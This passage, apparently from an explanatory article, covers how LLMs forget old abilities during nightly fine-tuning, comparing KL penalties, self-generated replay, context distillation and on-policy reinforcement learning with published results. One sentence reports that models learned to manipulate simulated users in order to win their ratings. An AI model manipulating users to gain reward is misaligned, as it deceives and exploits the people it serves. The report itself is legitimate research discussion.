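$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If Ines prefers the plain reply in 75% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the odds of a plain reply are $3^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's odds. At $\beta=1$, that raises the share of plain replies from 20% to 43%, and at $\beta=0.1$, to 99.99%. If she prefers the plain reply every time, the loss at any $\beta$ keeps falling as the ornate reply becomes less likely. The reference in DPO is therefore a weak safeguard against a consistent preference, including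 one for praise.

### Storing the reference and replacing it

With LoRA, the reference takes almost no extra storage as long as the provider hasn't merged anything into $W_0$, because the provider can switch the adapter off and run the base model. After merging, switching off the newest adapter gives only last night's model. To get the base model back, the provider has to subtract every saved adapter or keep a separate copy, which takes 16 gigabytes for 8 billion two-byte weights.

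Using last night's model as the reference is convenient, but the penalty then limits each night's change, not the total change, as with a moving anchor. In the two-reply example with $\beta=4$, a fixed base reference holds the share of plain replies at 36%. If the provider replaces the reference every night, each night's training covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so the share rises to 49% on the second night and 83% by the seventh.

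A fixed base reference has the opposite fault, because in a week when Ines sends no introductions, a penalty on that prompt pulls the share of plain replies back towards 20%. As with EWC, the provider can combine the two references, using the base model on prompts for algebra, Spanish and refusals, and a recent checkpoint on prompts for Ines's own lessons.

### Letting the model write its own replay data

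Computing a penalty on old inputs requires access to them, but developers rarely publish their training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead sampled text from a frozen copy of the model and added a replay term to the training loss. They tried two versions of this term, ordinary next-token loss on the sampled text and forward KL from the frozen copy at each token.

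On text that the frozen copy wrote, KL and next-token training have the same gradient on average, but KL's is less noisy. Suppose the frozen copy and the model being trained both give "the" a probability of 0.9 and "a" 0.1. The KL gradient is then zero. Next-token training still raises the score of "the" a little whenever the sample contains "the" and lowers it nine times as much whenever the sample contains "a", and these changes cancel out only over many samples.

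The most realistic test trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. KL on replayed text prevented almost all of this loss, and it worked equally well on the model's own text and on training data from a different model, OLMo 3. Next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forced the model to learn another kind of text, whereas KL only penalizes changes in its predictions. KL is therefore the better choice for a provider that has to replay somebody else's data.

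They generated the text by giving the chat model only the marker that starts a document. It wrote the title of a medical trial, an article about Cinderella and some Python code, among other things. None of these would call for a refusal, and the tests didn't cover refusals. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models tend to lose the abilities they gained in post-training, so a provider should add prompts that call for those abilities, like the 500 safety prompts that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used.

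Replay also can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English under the KL penalty. A model trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so the assistants most likely to fit on Ines's laptop may have the least spare capacity. Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from model size and training length rather than measuring it directly.

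Learning rate matters too, but below a certain point, halving it doubled the steps needed to learn the same amount and brought no further benefit. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and still forget little, which would suit a program that has to finish overnight.

In another test, on a model with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less maths than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. All the methods used a learning rate of 0.00001, which may have been too low for LoRA. The replay runs used full fine-tuning, so they don't show how well replay works with LoRA.

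In the test most similar to nightly updates, Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and reversing digits. Before each new task, they froze a new copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. The model forgot none of the earlier tasks. Over hundreds of nights, though, this method could preserve damage. If the copy's Spanish has already deteriorated, the copy generates bad Spanish, and the penalty then keeps the assistant's outputs close to it.

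### Context distillation

Context distillation uses KL to teach the new material itself. Padmanabhan and colleagues' version, called DiSC, trains a model on a document as follows:

1. Choose several places between sentences, five in their experiments.
2. At each place, give a frozen copy of the original model everything before it, and record its predictions for the next sentence.
3. Give the trained model only that next sentence, and train it to match the recorded predictions under forward KL.

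The copy has the earlier text in its context and the trained model does not, so the trained model can match the copy only by storing what that text says. For example, if Ines's correction says that the deadline is now 15 March, the trained model has to predict the following text without the correction. Because the target comes from the same model, it preserves the model's other behavior.

Padmanabhan and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, using the invented news stories from the experiment described earlier. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

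| Method | News questions | Instructions | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 40.1% | 69.8% | 27.6% | 75.0% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 75.9% | 43.5% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning, retention-selected | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 81.7% |
| DiSC, retention-selected | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 76.2% |

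The KL penalty helped only a little in these tests. It prevented most of the damage from the news stories on Qwen2.5-3B, but it didn't do so reliably across models and datasets.

For the last two rows, the researchers tried ten learning rates and picked the run that learned the most among those that lost no more than about five points on instructions, maths or code. This selection partly explains DiSC's good retention, so the fair comparison is with the row above it, which had similar retention but learned eight points less. DiSC learned more than fine-tuning in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 1 to 11 points, although one point on the biomedical test is only two questions.

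For each document, DiSC takes one pass through the frozen copy and one through the trained model, and it needs no generated text. The study covers one round of training per dataset, so we don't know how well the method works over many rounds.

### Training on the model's own replies

Training is on-policy if the model learns from replies it has just generated, and offline if the replies come from somewhere else. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with on-policy reinforcement learning and dozens with offline supervised training, then compared the best ones at equal scores on the new task. On maths, science questions and tool use, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty improved scores on the new task and hardly changed scores on older abilities. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply on maths.

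Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own replies and can lower the probability of bad ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers trained on science questions with four methods.

| | Correct replies only | Correct and incorrect replies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Offline | Supervised training | SimPO |

GRPO scores several replies to the same prompt and favours those that beat the group's average. 1–0 Reinforce trains only on the model's own correct replies. The two methods behaved alike and forgot less than SimPO, which behaved like supervised training. Forgetting evidently depends on where the replies come from, not on whether training also uses incorrect ones.

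Shenfeld and colleagues also prove why on-policy training tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose the assistant opens 50% of its drafts with the museum's history, 30% with the project's aim and 20% with a joke, and Ines accepts the first two kinds. Keeping only the accepted drafts gives 62.5% history and 37.5% aim. This distribution has a reverse KL of 0.22 from the starting model, the lowest possible without jokes. Training on another model's examples that always open with the aim would satisfy Ines equally, but the reverse KL would be 1.20.

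*Retaining by Doing* reports a similar comparison. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's gain on each target task and its average drop on the other tasks, which included two safety tests, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Target task | Supervised: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
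| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. So most of the protection against forgetting came from training on the model's own replies. Models also forgot little in supervised training if they generated new replies at the start of each pass through the data, but replies generated only once, before training, weren't enough to keep forgetting low.

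This is encouraging for a nightly program, which could have the current assistant write each night's practice replies. But on-policy training can't teach what the model never produces. If the assistant writes the right date, "15 March", only once in 10,000 drafts, a reward for it will rarely have anything to reinforce. On-policy training won't fix a bad reward either. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned manipulation from simulated users' ratings of the models' own replies.

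### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) combined on-policy training with context distillation. The model being trained, called the student, answers a question, then a teacher scores each token of the answer. The teacher is the same model with an expert's example in its prompt, and its weights slowly follow the student's. Because the student trains on its own answers, it never has to copy the expert's wording.

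Qwen2.5-7B learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn this way and kept the earlier skills, whereas with supervised training it lost each skill once training on the next began. After training the same way on articles about natural disasters in 2025, it answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised training. On indirect questions, the scores were 98% and 80%.

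The method needs a capable model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than supervised training because the model learned too little from the example in its prompt. The method also struggled to make large changes, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it hadn't done so before. Some student models began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text", although their prompts contained no such text.

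Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found much worse retention with a related method, SDPO, whose teacher is given feedback or solutions. They trained on maths, science, tool use and code in turn. With a frozen teacher, accuracy on competition maths rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage but fell back to 34% by the end. Tool use finished at 10%, down from 49% before any training. With a teacher whose weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at each update, the model collapsed in the third stage. The model trained with GRPO learned less at first but finished above the original model in every category.

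All of these methods train on the model's own replies, so doing that doesn't guarantee retention. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to scoring every token, which reinforces the teacher's quirks along with its knowledge. When they trained only on maths, the model averaged 65.3% on five tests with the fast-moving teacher. Updating the teacher by an equivalent amount every ten steps, and freezing it in between, raised the average to 71.8%. A reference that changes occasionally may be safer than one that changes continuously, although Wang and colleagues didn't report this test over the full sequence.

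### Theory and later challenges

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. It distinguishes forgetting in which the share of old behaviour shrinks to zero from forgetting in which the old behaviour survives but becomes distorted.

Let $w$ be the share of old behaviour. If old and new don't overlap and the model already represents both perfectly, the forward KL from new data alone is

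$$\log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

This is 0.69 when $w$ is one half and zero when $w$ is zero, so supervised training on new data keeps removing the old behaviour even when the model has nothing left to learn from that data. If some of the training data is old, the best $w$ equals the old fraction. Reverse KL towards a target that contains both behaviours is lowest at the right mixture, and minimising it distorts the old behaviour only where the two behaviours overlap.

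The two cases differ in their targets as well as in the direction of KL, which weakens the argument for reverse KL. The supervised target contains only new data, while the reinforcement learning target includes the old behaviour by assumption. By the paper's formula, forward KL towards the full mixture would also keep the right share of the old behaviour, so whether the target includes that behaviour matters more here than the direction of KL.

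Replay has a different role under reverse KL, where it ensures that training includes old behaviour but doesn't change the optimum. Without replay, if old behaviour makes up 1% of a model's outputs, a batch of 32 samples will contain none of it 72% of the time. The theory also shows that one method with a frozen reference can preserve only what the reference contains, so using the base model as the reference can't preserve Ines's deadline.

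*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests another reason why supervised training causes forgetting. In a simplified classifier, even correct examples caused forgetting if they also taught a style specific to the task, because fitting the style shifted the boundary between meanings. Reinforcement learning avoided this under idealised conditions. For Ines, the style is often what training is meant to teach, so training can't simply ignore it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that when a real model was trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of its internal circuits than supervised training did, but learned more slowly.

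*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* most directly challenges the claim that reinforcement learning protects old abilities. Its researchers suspected that earlier studies had used tasks the models already knew, so they trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent image tasks, one after another, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks.

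| Method | Just after each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, but GSPO, a variant of GRPO, still lowered the model's average on eleven general tests from 59.5% to 50.9%. The KL penalty improved this model's final score, but across three model sizes it consistently reduced learning without consistently improving the final score. The paper attributes this to computing the penalty only on the current task's inputs.

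CPO, the paper's own method, finds the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. Protecting the same number of random weights gave only 56.2%. So a weight penalty can work where an output penalty on the wrong inputs fails, though CPO needs task boundaries to choose the weights.

### Costs for a user stream

Replaying Ines's old chats means keeping them, including drafts that may name donors or staff. Text sampled from the base model contains none of her data, but it doesn't protect anything she has taught the assistant. Text sampled from her current assistant could protect what she has taught it without keeping the old chats, but it could repeat private details from them. If she deletes a conversation, the provider would have to delete any replay text that came from it, and even then the adapter might generate the same details again the next night.

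The extra computation can be modest. Marek and colleagues usually made the replay batch a quarter the size of the batch of new data. A training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, and the replay batch also needs one forward pass through the reference model, so the total rises by about a third. The nightly program of Dennis and colleagues would then take about 2 hours on a data-centre GPU instead of 1.5. Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised training, so 8.2 hours of training on a consumer card would become 33. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) also warns that reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation, and that preserving a model's behaviour can preserve its biases and unsafe abilities.

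It is harder to decide when to stop protecting an old behaviour. On Monday night the provider might save ten of the assistant's plain introductions, and from then on penalise any change in how it predicts them. If Ines really wants expansive prose from Friday, that penalty trains the assistant against her new preference. The provider can drop the introductions once it knows she has changed her mind, but keeping them for one more week makes it harder for the assistant to show her the new style.
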